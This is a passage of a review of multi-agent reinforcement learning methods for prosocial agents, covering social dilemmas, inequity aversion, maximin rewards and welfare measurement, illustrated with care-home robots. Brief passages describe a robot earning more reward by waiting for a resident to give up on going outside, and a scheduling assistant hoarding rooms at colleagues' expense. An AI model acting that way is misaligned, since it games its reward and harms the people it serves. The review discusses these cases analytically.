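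In Clean Up, five agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. Agents that ignored one another rarely cleaned. Agents in the most productive group could see everyone's true rewards and valued the average reward of the others. They collected 1,530 apples, but the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. A group that used the self-referenced estimates and disliked inequality collected about 12% fewer apples, and each member did about a fifth of the eating and cleaning. Agents in that group also estimated everyone's future prospects, so they didn't judge that a cleaner was doing badly just before the apples grew. The more equal division therefore cannot be attributed to the self-referenced estimates alone.

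Mohamed and colleagues then made two of the five agents value an apple at 2 points instead of 1. The others could no longer estimate those agents' rewards correctly, but the groups with self-referenced estimates still shared more evenly than those that saw the true rewards. No group gave more apples to the agents that valued them more, even when it saw the true rewards, so better information about what others want would not have been enough to change this.

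They also limited each agent's view to a 15-by-15 window. Agents that valued the others' gains kept cooperating when they used the estimates to adjust how they learned from each action. Those that disliked inequality and added the estimates to their reward stopped cooperating. Their reward estimates were as accurate as before, but with a partial view they misjudged the others' future prospects and reacted to inequalities that did not exist. Every agent still received the others' observations and actions during training, so the method still requires watching everybody, even though it depends less on a full view of the map.

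#### Caring about those who help

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, set the weight by what another agent does for the learner. Their agent, LASE, gives away part of its reward at every step. The share for another agent *j* is

*w*_j = (*Q* with *j*'s actual action − average *Q* over the actions *j* might have taken) / *M*

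where *Q* is LASE's own expected return and *M* is a scaling factor. It treats a negative result as zero. The average uses a prediction of *j*'s behaviour, which LASE makes by guessing what *j* can see from its own limited view.

Suppose a care worker holds a door open for the robot, which raises its expected return to 8. Had she let it close, the return would have been 4. If the robot had thought both equally likely, its average expected return would have been 6. With only one other agent, *M* is the difference between the best and worst cases, 4, so she receives (8 − 6)/4, or half, of the robot's reward. If the robot had been certain she would hold the door, the average would also have been 8, so a helper the robot considers perfectly reliable receives nothing.

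In a version of Clean Up with four LASE agents, one did all the cleaning and earned nothing directly, but the other three gave it part of their rewards. On a scale where 1 is perfect equality, the group scored about 0.80, compared with 0.50 for agents trained to maximise the group's total reward. Kong and colleagues also paired a LASE agent with scripted partners, and the LASE agent gave more to a partner that always cleaned than to one that never did.

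Unlike a fixed generous weight, LASE's rule protects an agent from partners who would exploit it. But it measures how useful someone is to the agent rather than how much they need. The sympathy framework lowers β when an action leaves the other badly off, while LASE gives nothing to a person whose actions don't affect its own return. A linen robot following this rule would give no weight to a resident with dementia waiting at the garden door, because she does nothing for the robot.

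## When all the agents are learning

The ghost in Senadeera and colleagues' Pac-Man followed a fixed policy, so it could not change its behaviour when Pac-Man began to spare it. Many agents that share a building or a road will be learners themselves, and may copy a considerate agent, punish it or take advantage of it.

Suppose two companies each supply the care home with a delivery robot that learns. After each delivery, a robot can put the shared trolley back (cooperate) or leave it where it is (defect). If both put it back, each scores 3 points. If neither does, each scores 1. If only one does, that robot scores 0 and the other scores 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example of a social dilemma, in which each agent has a reason to act selfishly but all do worse if everyone is selfish than if everyone cooperates.

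A selfish robot defects whatever its partner does, because defecting earns it 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. The result changes if the designers reward one robot with the sum of both payoffs. If its partner cooperates, its reward is 6 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If its partner defects, its reward is 5 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. This robot always cooperates, so a selfish partner learns to defect and leaves it with 0 as its own payoff.

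Changing the selfishness weight β doesn't solve the problem. If the robot considers one round at a time, no fixed weight makes it cooperate only with partners who cooperate. It always cooperates when β is below 0.6 and always defects when β is above 0.8. Between these values, it defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors, the reverse of what a designer would want. At 0.7, for example, defecting against a cooperator scores 3.5 while cooperating scores 3, and cooperating with a defector scores 1.5 while defecting scores 1.

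### Moral rewards in three games

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, paired Q-learners that had different rewards. The moral rewards replace the game's payoff instead of adding to it:

| Agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own payoff |
| Utilitarian | The sum of both payoffs |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the last round, otherwise 0 |
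| Virtue-equality | 1 − (difference between the payoffs)/(sum of the payoffs) |
| Virtue-kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| Virtue-mixed | The average of the equality reward and a kindness reward of 1 or 0 |

In *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (2023), the same three researchers call this a hybrid approach, because the designer states a moral principle and the agent learns from experience how to act on it.

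Each pair played 10,000 rounds of one of three games, and the researchers repeated this 100 times:

| Game | Both cooperate | Both defect | Only one defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 each | 2 each | Defector 4, cooperator 1 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4 each | 1 each | Defector 5, cooperator 2 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 each | 2 each | Defector 4, cooperator 1 |

In the Volunteer's Dilemma, each agent does best if the other does the work, but both do worst if neither does it. In the Stag Hunt, an agent does best by cooperating if its partner also cooperates, so its only reason to defect is the risk that its partner will.

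The utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents always cooperated with one another in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish agent exploited all four in every run. Mixing equality with kindness did not protect the mixed agent, because it still scores more for cooperating with a defector (0.7) than for defecting (0.5).

The equality agent protected itself against defectors, because against them it scores 1 for defecting, which makes the payoffs equal, and 0.4 for cooperating. But mutual defection is just as equal as mutual cooperation, and two equality agents ended up defecting in half their runs. The equality agent also exploited the four cooperative types in 15–20% of runs, though longer training slowly corrected this.

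The deontological agent may have cooperated with defectors only because of how the program chose between equal Q-values. Its reward is 0 for either move against a partner who has just defected, so the formula gives it no reason to cooperate. If the program had broken these ties by defecting, the agent would have played tit-for-tat, copying its partner's last move, and the selfish agent could not have exploited it in every round.

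In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a selfish or equality agent exploited the cooperative types in 56–57% of runs. In the Stag Hunt, the selfish agent exploited its partners in at most 43% of runs. Both figures probably reflect unfinished learning. Against a partner that always cooperates, a fully trained selfish agent would always defect in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where defecting earns 5 points and cooperating 4. It would never defect in the Stag Hunt, where cooperating earns 5 and defecting 4. Early in training, however, the agents move mostly at random. In both games each move then earns about 3 points on average, so a selfish agent at first learns little about which move is better.

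### Choosing partners in a mixed population

Considerate agents might avoid exploitation if they could choose their partners. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) tested this in populations of 16 learners. They left out the mixed agent and added four antisocial types with opposite aims, such as one that earned a reward for defecting. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each of the other eight types. In every episode, each agent saw everyone's last move, picked a partner and played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

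Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority did best, with about 70% of agents cooperating by the end. Those with a deontological majority reached only about 60%, although the deontological agents cooperated almost always. They preferred antisocial partners, who exploited them, and they collected less game reward than any other type.

Their reward explains this choice. A deontological agent can break its norm only against a partner who has just cooperated. About 5% of its moves were random, and half of those were defections, so it lost an average of 0.125 points in each game with a cooperator and none with a defector. This resembles the norm avoidance that Alcaraz describes, since the agent escapes penalties by choosing partners the norm does not protect.

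A lone selfish agent usually defected in most of the populations. Its cooperation rate fell to about 10% among utilitarians and was highest among equality agents, at close to 40%. This is probably because an equality agent scores highest when it matches its partner's move, so a selfish agent with a record of cooperating can expect better treatment from it. Utilitarian and kind agents have no such reason to treat cooperators and defectors differently.

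### Guilt and envy

An earlier method used inequality as a correction to the agent's own reward instead of a replacement for it. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In a group of *N* agents, agent *i* receives

*u*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *a*/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − *g*/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0)

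where the sums run over all the other agents *j*. The weight *a* sets how much the agent minds earning less than others, which the researchers compare to envy. The weight *g* sets how much it minds earning more, which they compare to guilt.

If one of the trolley robots has a *g* of 0.5, defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 points for cooperating. Cooperating with a defector is worth 0 at best, less than the 1 point for defecting. The robot therefore cooperates only with cooperators, a behavior that no fixed selfishness weight could produce.

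In longer games, agents earn rewards at different times, so comparing their rewards at a single step would mean little. Hughes and colleagues compare running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less. Every agent can see everyone's total.

They tested groups of five in two games. In Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, ordinary learners failed to cooperate, but in groups of guilty agents two members cleaned consistently and the group collected many apples. Envy did not help in this game. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more uneaten apples are nearby, and never return to a patch that agents have picked bare. Guilt helped only a little in Harvest, but a single envious agent was enough to make the group's harvest sustainable. It did this by fining the others. Each fine took 1 point from the envious agent and 50 from its target, and the group lost a huge amount of reward to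 fines.

Hughes and colleagues think these feelings act as an early warning. The damage from overharvesting appears so long after the act that a learner can hardly connect the two, whereas guilt and envy arise almost at once. When the researchers delayed these signals, the benefit disappeared.

They also acknowledge that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", because guilt produced cooperation in Clean Up only when the whole group had it. The trolley robot can respond to a defector by defecting without hurting anyone else, but an agent in Clean Up that stops cleaning the river leaves fewer apples for everyone, including itself and any other cleaners. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2026) develops the approach by combining altruism with fairness and applying both to expected future rewards instead of past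 ones.

### Improving the position of the worst-off

The philosopher John Rawls proposed maximin, the principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible. An agent rewarded with the lower of the two payoffs would do well in the trolley example. It scores more by cooperating with a cooperator (3 rather than 0) and by defecting against a defector (1 rather than 0). It protects itself from defectors because its own payoff can be the lower one.

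Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, built maximin into learners called RAWL·E agents. Each decision works as follows:

1. The agent observes its surroundings and everyone's well-being, which depends on their health and on how many berries they carry.
2. It chooses an action with a deep Q-network.
3. An ethics module compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after the action.
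4. The agent receives an extra 0.4 points if the lowest well-being rose, and loses 0.4 if the agent could have raised it but did not.
5. The agent adds this to its ordinary reward and updates its network.

The paper's general formula instead subtracts points whenever the lowest well-being falls. But everyone's health declines at each step, so an agent could lose points even when it had no way to help.

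Four agents gather berries, eat them or throw them to one another. In the "capabilities" scenario, tall agents can pick berries only from trees and short ones only from the ground. In the "allotment" scenario, each agent can pick only from its own plot, and some plots grow more than others. Agents in the comparison group have no ethics module and get 1 point for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing one. A RAWL·E agent gets 0.8 for eating, or 0.4 if it could have helped the worst-off instead, and 0.9 for a throw that raises the lowest well-being.

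These are the averages over 2,000 episodes of the allotment scenario:

| Measure | Comparison group | RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (0 is perfect equality) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Inequality of berries eaten | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |
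| Steps survived, out of 50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The differences in the fewest berries eaten and in the total eaten were not statistically significant. Still, the worst-off agent's well-being rose by about half, and the group as a whole was no worse off. The differences were in the same direction in the capabilities scenario, but smaller.

RAWL·E groups also developed more norms of sharing. Woodgate and colleagues count a behaviour as a norm when 90% of the agents adopt it. One such norm was for an agent to throw a berry when it was healthy and had berries to spare but its neighbour was doing badly.

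Two features of the experiment limit these findings. The researchers lowered the RAWL·E agents' rewards for eating and finding berries so that the ethics module would not increase their total reward. This made selfish actions less attractive, which may account for part of the extra sharing. Also, every agent in a RAWL·E group followed the same principle. A selfish learner in that group might learn to stop foraging and live on the berries that others threw to it whenever it became the worst-off.

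### Combining several principles

Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, extended this design to several principles at once. Their agent, PriENE, starts from egoism, which the ordinary task reward represents. After each action, three other principles each judge whether things have improved, worsened or stayed the same:

- Utilitarianism looks at the total well-being of the group.
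- Maximin looks at the lowest well-being.
- Egalitarianism adds up how far each agent is from the average.

The agent adds the average of the three judgements to its reward. Suppose each judgement is worth 1, 0 or −1. If the richest agent throws a berry to the poorest, the total stays the same, the lowest well-being rises and inequality falls, so the average is about 0.67. If the richest agent picks another berry for itself, the total rises, the lowest well-being stays the same and inequality grows, so the average is 0.

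Woodgate and Ajmeri compared PriENE with agents that followed one principle each. In their scenario, each agent could collect berries of only one colour, and some colours were more common. They ran 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps:

| Group | Inequality | Total berries | Fewest berries | Most berries | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism | 0.43 | 69.12 | 2.06 | 35.48 | 95.08 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.48 | 77.14 | 1.96 | 42.90 | 100.55 |
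| Maximin | 0.42 | 79.51 | 2.09 | 37.95 | 106.20 |
| Egalitarianism | 0.38 | 65.82 | 3.23 | 29.28 | 94.83 |
| PriENE | 0.37 | 78.64 | 2.81 | 35.00 | 106.85 |

PriENE had the least inequality and the longest survival, though its lead over the runner-up was tiny on both. It came second on the worst-off agent's berries and on the total. These results are preliminary, and Woodgate and Ajmeri do not report whether the differences are statistically significant.

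The groups that used a single principle did surprisingly badly on that principle's own measure. The maximin group left its worst-off agent with hardly more berries than the egoists did, and the utilitarian group did not have the largest total. One possible reason is that each judgement reflects only the direction of a change. A utilitarian agent gets the same bonus for a large improvement in the total as for a small one, so it isn't really maximising the total. The weak maximin result also suggests that RAWL·E's success may depend on the details of the scenario. As with RAWL·E, all the agents in a group used the same method.

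### Making cooperation conditional

Being exploited does not by itself make a considerate agent selfish. The trolley robot whose reward is the sum of both payoffs still gets 5 when its partner takes everything, only 1 less than from mutual cooperation. It will keep cooperating for as long as it runs. But the company that supplied it may notice that its robot's own payoff is 0 while the competitor's is 5, and replace it with a selfish one.

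The robot could avoid this by making its cooperation conditional. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) calls an agent robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating when it has evidence that its partner is uncooperative. Tit-for-tat is the simplest example. Against a tit-for-tat robot that starts by cooperating, and with a discount factor of 0.9, a selfish partner earns 30 points by always cooperating, about 26 by alternating and 14 by always defecting. Cooperation is its best choice as long as the discount factor is above two-thirds. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives similar conditions for reinforcement learners in a wider range of settings, and also concludes that selfish agents can come to cooperate if they value the future enough.

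Learners do not always find the better strategy, though. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) describes a population of agents that adjust how likely they are to cooperate after a partner's last move. When all of them learned at the same rate, they ended up always defecting. When their learning rates varied, they settled on generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection, and earned close to the most the group could get. In this population, the learning rate, which designers usually treat as a technical setting, determined whether the agents cooperated.

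*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a learner that works much like tit-for-tat in games where no single move counts as defecting. Like Empathic DQN, it uses its own Q-function to estimate the value of its partner's position. It adds this estimate to its own value to learn a cooperative policy, and subtracts it to learn a hostile one. It starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of how much worse off its partner's moves leave it than a cooperative partner's would. When the total passes a threshold, the learner uses the hostile policy for a set number of steps, then cooperates again.

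The agent played a Prisoner's Dilemma with a selfish learner. Two cooperators got 3 points each, and a player that defected against a cooperator got 4. A version of the agent that only cooperated earned 0.7 points per round, while its partner earned 3.7. With the switch, the agent and its partner together earned 5.99 of a possible 6 points. Two selfish learners together earned only 2. Both players learned throughout, and the agent did not need to see its partner's rewards.

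The switch was less useful in a two-player version of Clean Up. The pair earned 16 points with it, 18 when the agent only cooperated, and 14 when both learners were selfish, but the margins of error are too wide to rank the three. Neither player can easily tell whether the other is refusing to clean or has not learned to. Morri and colleagues limited their method to two players because in a larger group an agent may not know who defected, and its hostile policy could harm those who cooperated.

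### Punishing defectors

Enforcement can target the defector alone, but whoever carries it out has to give something up. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the time and effort it takes to stop someone smoking in public. A selfish agent would prefer to leave this to others, so punishment creates a social dilemma of its own.

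In this method, each agent first trains a network to predict which actions by another agent would reduce its own reward most. It treats those actions as defections and punishes the worse ones more heavily. It also tracks whether the other agent defects less after punishment. If not, it punishes less often, so it doesn't keep giving up reward to punish an agent that will never change.

One test was a public goods game with five agents. Each can put 1 point into a pot, which the game triples and divides equally, so an agent that contributes gets back 0.6 points of its own contribution and loses 0.4. If the other four each fine it more than 0.1 points for keeping its point, it does better to contribute. In practice, the agents needed larger fines to learn to contribute. All of them contributed when the fine was at least 0.3, even when the punisher lost 1.4 points for each fine. With a fine of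 0.2, they all contributed only if the punisher lost 0.4 points or less.

The method also earned high group rewards in four more complex games, including a version of Köster and colleagues' foraging game in which some agents can pick forbidden berries that spoil the harvest for everyone. Groups earned 439 points in the foraging game, but only 61 when the researchers replaced the trained network with an untrained one. Reducing ineffective punishment mattered against partners that always defected, but it made almost no difference when all the agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting.

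Tang and colleagues do not explain why a selfish agent would punish others when doing so leaves it worse off. Their agents punish according to a fixed rule, so they cannot learn to leave punishment to others. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents, which learned norms from public sanctions, also had a built-in motive to punish. A company that supplied a robot for the care home could save money by leaving out the punishment rule and relying on other companies' robots to enforce the norms.

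The rule also defines a defection by its effect on the punisher. A robot following this rule would fine another robot for blocking its path with a trolley, but not for leaving the trolley in front of the garden door, where it blocks only a resident.

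## Whose welfare counts and how it is measured

Before a robot can take account of the resident at the garden door, its designers need a measure of how well she is doing. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), a survey of ethical principles for AI, concludes that nobody can implement any of these principles without first defining welfare. The researchers in earlier sections measured welfare by rewards, returns, options and empowerment, which fit different ideas of what makes a life go well.

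### Three accounts of welfare

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the main theories into three groups. Hedonists think welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists think it is getting what you want. Objective list theorists think some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people even if they neither enjoy nor want them. Economist and philosopher Amartya Sen's *capability approach* is close to the last group, but it focuses on what a person is really able to do and be, whether or not she chooses it.

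An agent's reward is the obvious stand-in for experience, since both go up and down from moment to moment. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, equate reward with pleasure but argue that happiness is something else. They define it as the gap between how things turn out and what the agent expected:

happiness = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *V* is the agent's own estimate of its value function. In one of Daswani and Leike's examples, a passenger gets a free drink just before she hears that the plane's engines have failed. Her reward goes up, but her expected return collapses, so she is unhappy. Daswani and Leike compared their formula with the happiness people reported during a smartphone gambling experiment. People's total winnings predicted these reports about as well as the formula did, so the test was inconclusive.

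In a care home, this definition could hide a serious harm. Suppose the robot wakes a resident every night, giving her a reward of −10 each time, and she has come to expect it. With a discount factor of 0.9, her value is −100 both before and after each night, so her happiness is −10 − 90 + 100 = 0. Daswani and Leike prove that any agent that knows its world has an expected happiness of zero. Her reward would still be −10 each night, but no robot can read a resident's pleasure directly.

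Economists faced the same difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they turned from pleasure to preferences largely because pleasure is inside people's heads, while choices can be observed. An expected return based on an inferred reward function measures preference satisfaction, since it estimates how far a person will get what her choices suggest she wants. The two accounts of welfare can give different answers. If the robot kept a resident happy with a film of the garden, a hedonist would have no complaint, but a desire theorist would object that she wanted to be outside.

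Measures based on available options and empowerment are closest to Sen's concept of capabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains his view with a bicycle, which gives most people transport but does nothing for a person without legs. A measure of welfare should therefore depend on what each person can do with the things around her. However, Sen rejects simply counting options. A tenth brand of washing powder matters less than a vote, and wiping out malaria improves people's lives without adding to their number of options.

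Heitzig and Potham based their measure of power partly on Sen's work, but one of their axioms requires it to depend only on how attainable a person's goals are, not on what the goals are. A goal involving washing powder therefore counts as much as one involving the vote. They justify this by arguing that a robot would need a deep understanding of human life to rank goals, and that even philosophers struggle to list basic capabilities. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) argues, by contrast, that removing an obstacle counts as assistance only if it lets the recipient pursue projects that add to her real freedom or well-being.

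### What behaviour leaves open

A robot that measures welfare by how well people's preferences are satisfied has to infer those preferences, and even unlimited observation would not identify them uniquely, because different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Doubling an agent's rewards or adding potential-based shaping rewards does not change its optimal policy, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal.

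Adding a constant to every reward also leaves behaviour unchanged, as long as the agent cannot affect how long it runs. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, discusses a pole-balancing program that gets −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise. If its designer added a large number to each reward, every reward would be positive and the program would balance the pole in the same way. So a robot that infers a resident's rewards from her behaviour may learn which of two evenings she prefers, but not whether either is good for her.

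The robot also has to assume something about how well people pursue their goals. A resident who tries the linen cupboard every afternoon may want linen, or may be looking for the toilet. In principle, the same behaviour could come from someone who skilfully pursues one goal or from someone who wants the opposite and always fails. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that preferring the simplest explanation does not resolve this ambiguity. An observer needs some independent knowledge of what people want or what mistakes they make.

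Without that knowledge, the robot will treat mistakes and habits as preferences. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he is allergic to cherries. It also discusses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he sees without getting anything out of it. The philosopher Chris Heathwood responds to such cases by arguing that welfare depends on what genuinely attracts a person, not on everything she is disposed to do. A robot sees only what she does. If a retired baker still gets up at four every morning, it cannot tell from this whether she likes the early start or would be glad of help to sleep longer.

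One remedy is to satisfy the preferences people would have if they were informed and reasoned well. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), points out that this would prevent many errors, but someone would have to choose how to correct the preferences people actually show. The remedy would also do little about preferences that are unethical or harm the person who has them.

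Other preferences are informed but come from having too little. Sen calls these *adaptive* preferences, and his examples include beggars, landless labourers and overworked servants who have come to accept their circumstances. Suppose the garden door has been locked for a year and a resident has stopped trying the handle. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm trained on her current behaviour would infer that she does not care about the garden. Measures based on what she can reach do better because they reflect the locked door whether or not she still tries to open it.

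A robot can also cause such a change itself. If its reward depends on how well her preferences are satisfied, it can earn more by waiting for her to give up on the garden than by fetching the key, even though satisfying a preference it has produced may not make her life better. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns of a similar problem with AI systems that act on a person's stated goal while gradually reducing her ability to revise it.

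### Comparing one person with another

When the robot can help only one of two residents, it needs to compare how much each would benefit. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that there is no scientific way to make this comparison, because economists can observe what each person prefers but not whether one person gets more satisfaction than another. He retold a story about a Brahmin who said he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins disagreed, but thought nobody could prove the man wrong scientifically.

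John Harsanyi, another economist, replied in the 1950s that people compare one another's welfare all the time by imagining themselves with another person's tastes and upbringing, which is possible because human minds are broadly alike. He also proved that if individuals and society are all rational about risk, and society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual welfare. The theorem does not determine the weights, so Harsanyi still needed the comparisons that Robbins had called unscientific to set them.

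Welfare is hard to compare across learning agents, which have even less in common than people do. Daswani and Leike wanted a measure of happiness that was comparable across agents, but multiplying an agent's rewards also multiplies its happiness, so only the sign is meaningful. They suggest that one agent could judge another's experiences by its own value function, much as Empathic DQN does. The numbers would then be on one scale, but two agents could each conclude that the other was happier.

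The sympathy framework instead rescales the weights it infers so that they add up to the same total as the learner's own. Unfortunately, this can make the same harm count for less when it happens to someone who cares about more things. Suppose one resident minds only being hurt, at −10 points. Another minds being hurt just as much, and also minds noise, cold and missed meals, at −10 points each. If a robot rescales both sets of weights to a total of 10, hurting the first resident counts as −10 and hurting the second as −2.5. If it had to hurt one of them, it would choose the second.

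Designers have other ways to rescale. They can give everybody the same range, so that the distance between a person's best and worst outcomes is always equal, or the same variance, so that everyone's values have the same spread across the available options. The table shows how much hurting the second resident counts when hurting the first counts as −10:

| Method | The robot can cause any combination of the four harms | The robot can cause at most one of them |
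|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | −10 | −10 |
| Equal total weight | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Equal range | −2.5 | −10 |
| Equal variance | −5 | −10 |

The last two methods treat the residents alike in the right-hand column, but their results depend on what else the robot could do. Giving the robot a new option could therefore change how much the same injury counts.

Heitzig and Potham avoid rescaling by building their measure from the probability that a person attains each goal, which always lies between 0 and 1. This bound rules out the "utility monster", an imaginary being whose welfare gains are so large that everyone else would have to serve it. But the method doesn't measure how strongly a person wants anything, so it treats a passing whim the same as her deepest wish.

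### Voting between moral theories

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, address a similar problem with the scales of moral theories instead of people. Their agent is unsure which theory is correct, so it gives each one a *credence*, the probability that it is. If the agent added up the theories' scores, weighted by credence, any theory with large numbers would have too much influence. Ecoffet and Lehman want a theory's influence to depend on its credence, not its units.

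In *variance voting*, the agent chooses the action with the highest total of

Σ *C*ᵢ × (*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − μᵢ(*s*)) / σᵢ

where *C*ᵢ is the credence of theory *i*, *Q*ᵢ is the theory's Q-value for the action, and μᵢ is its average Q-value over all actions in that state. The spread σᵢ comes from averaging the variance over the states the agent meets. A decision that matters unusually much to a theory therefore gives that theory a stronger vote.

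They tested this on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit several people. In one version, the agent can push a large man in front of it, switch it to a track with two people on it, or do nothing. The utilitarian theory counts everyone who is harmed. The deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, and treats pushing the man as especially bad. With five people in danger, credences of 50% each, and the variance calculated from this one decision, the scores are:

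| Action | Utilitarian value | Deontological value | Combined vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −0.20 |
| Switch the trolley | −2 | −1 | 0.39 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −0.20 |

The agent switches the trolley, which is not the best option under either theory but is acceptable under both. Multiplying all the deontological values by 100 would make doing nothing score highest in the plain weighted sum, but it would not change the result of variance voting.

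Its weakness appears when an agent has an option that no theory recommends. Suppose there is one person on the side track, the large man is absent, and the agent's credence in utilitarianism is 60%. Again counting only this decision, the agent switches the trolley. Now add a "doomsday" button, which scores −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. The agent will never press it, but the button spreads out the utilitarian values so much that the difference between one victim and five has little effect on the decision, and the agent lets the trolley hit the five.

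The same could happen if designers used variance to compare people. For a resident with a severe allergy, one outcome is far worse than any other. Equalising her variance with other residents' would leave her with little influence over the temperature of her room or when she eats breakfast.

In Ecoffet and Lehman's other method, Nash voting, each theory learns how to distribute a fixed budget of votes over an episode. The doomsday button did not affect the outcome in their test. But in a single decision, the theory with the higher credence always determined the outcome, even when it had little at stake, and the agent never chose the compromise of switching the trolley in the version with the large man. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, saving votes became useful, and the stakes began to affect the outcome. Ecoffet and Lehman do not say which method is better. The economist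 Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that no deterministic voting system can have all the properties they would like, so the choice depends on which failure would do the least damage.

### Adding up, protecting the worst-off, or avoiding harm

Even when everyone's welfare is measured on a common scale, designers must decide how to combine the scores. Harsanyi argued for adding them up because a fair judge should choose as if she had an equal chance of being anyone affected. She would then want the highest average welfare, which in a group of fixed size also means the highest total.

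The usual objection, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Sen, Bernard Williams and John Rawls, is that adding up welfare ignores the distinction between persons. In the example of the shared hoist, place A saves two care workers 4 steps each but adds 5 for a third, who gains nothing from her colleagues' savings. Supporters of adding can reply that any other choice also burdens someone. Leaving the hoist where it is makes two people walk 8 extra steps between them to spare one person 5. Supporters can also argue that the same help usually does more for somebody who is badly off. Sen's counterexample is a disabled person who needs expensive equipment to reach the same level of welfare as others. If each pound does less for her, maximising the total takes money away from her.

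Rawls argued for maximin, the principle behind RAWL·E and the worst-case rule, by imagining people who do not know what position they will have in society. If they also had no basis for estimating the probabilities, he argued, they would make sure that the worst position was bearable. Harsanyi objected that maximin would impose any loss on the many for the slightest gain to the worst-off. Rawls replied that he meant the principle for the basic institutions of a society and not for small-scale matters, such as how a doctor should treat patients. This reply may defend maximin as a principle for constitutions, but it does not support using it for a robot's everyday decisions, such as where to leave a hoist.

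Alamdari and colleagues mention a compromise called the generalised Gini function, which gives the most weight to whoever is worst off and less to each better-off person in turn. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, place B scores −4, place A −4.5, and leaving the hoist alone about −4.7. Place B ranks first, as it does under maximin, but place A comes second instead of last because the function also gives weight to the two workers who gain.

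A designer could instead count only harms, as the no-credit rule does. Many deontological theories treat causing harm as worse than failing to prevent it. A robot also has no authority to decide that one worker should walk further so that others can walk less. But counting only harms protects whatever arrangement is already in place. A resident who has never been able to open the garden door loses nothing when the robot leaves it shut. Defenders can answer that the rule limits only what the robot does on its own initiative, so staff can still tell it to open the door. That is a good answer where staff pay attention, but they are most likely to overlook a resident who never objects.

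These rules also need different information. Suppose a robot's designers add 100 points to all their estimates of one resident's welfare. Nothing in her behaviour would reveal the error. A robot that maximises the sum will act as before, and so will one that counts only losses from each person's starting point. A robot that follows maximin may stop helping her, because she no longer appears to be the worst-off. Maximin therefore relies on how good or bad each person's life is overall, which behaviour doesn't reveal.

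### Who gets left out

All these rules apply only to individuals whom the designers include. Most of the systems in the earlier sections count agents whose rewards the designers wrote down, supplied as value functions or chose to infer, and treat everyone else as part of the environment.

Bystanders are the clearest example of people whose welfare an agent can overlook. Yang et al. describe a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. It may treat the lost flexibility of the manager's colleagues as part of the environment, without intending to harm them. The colleagues never agreed to this and may not know why the rooms are always full.

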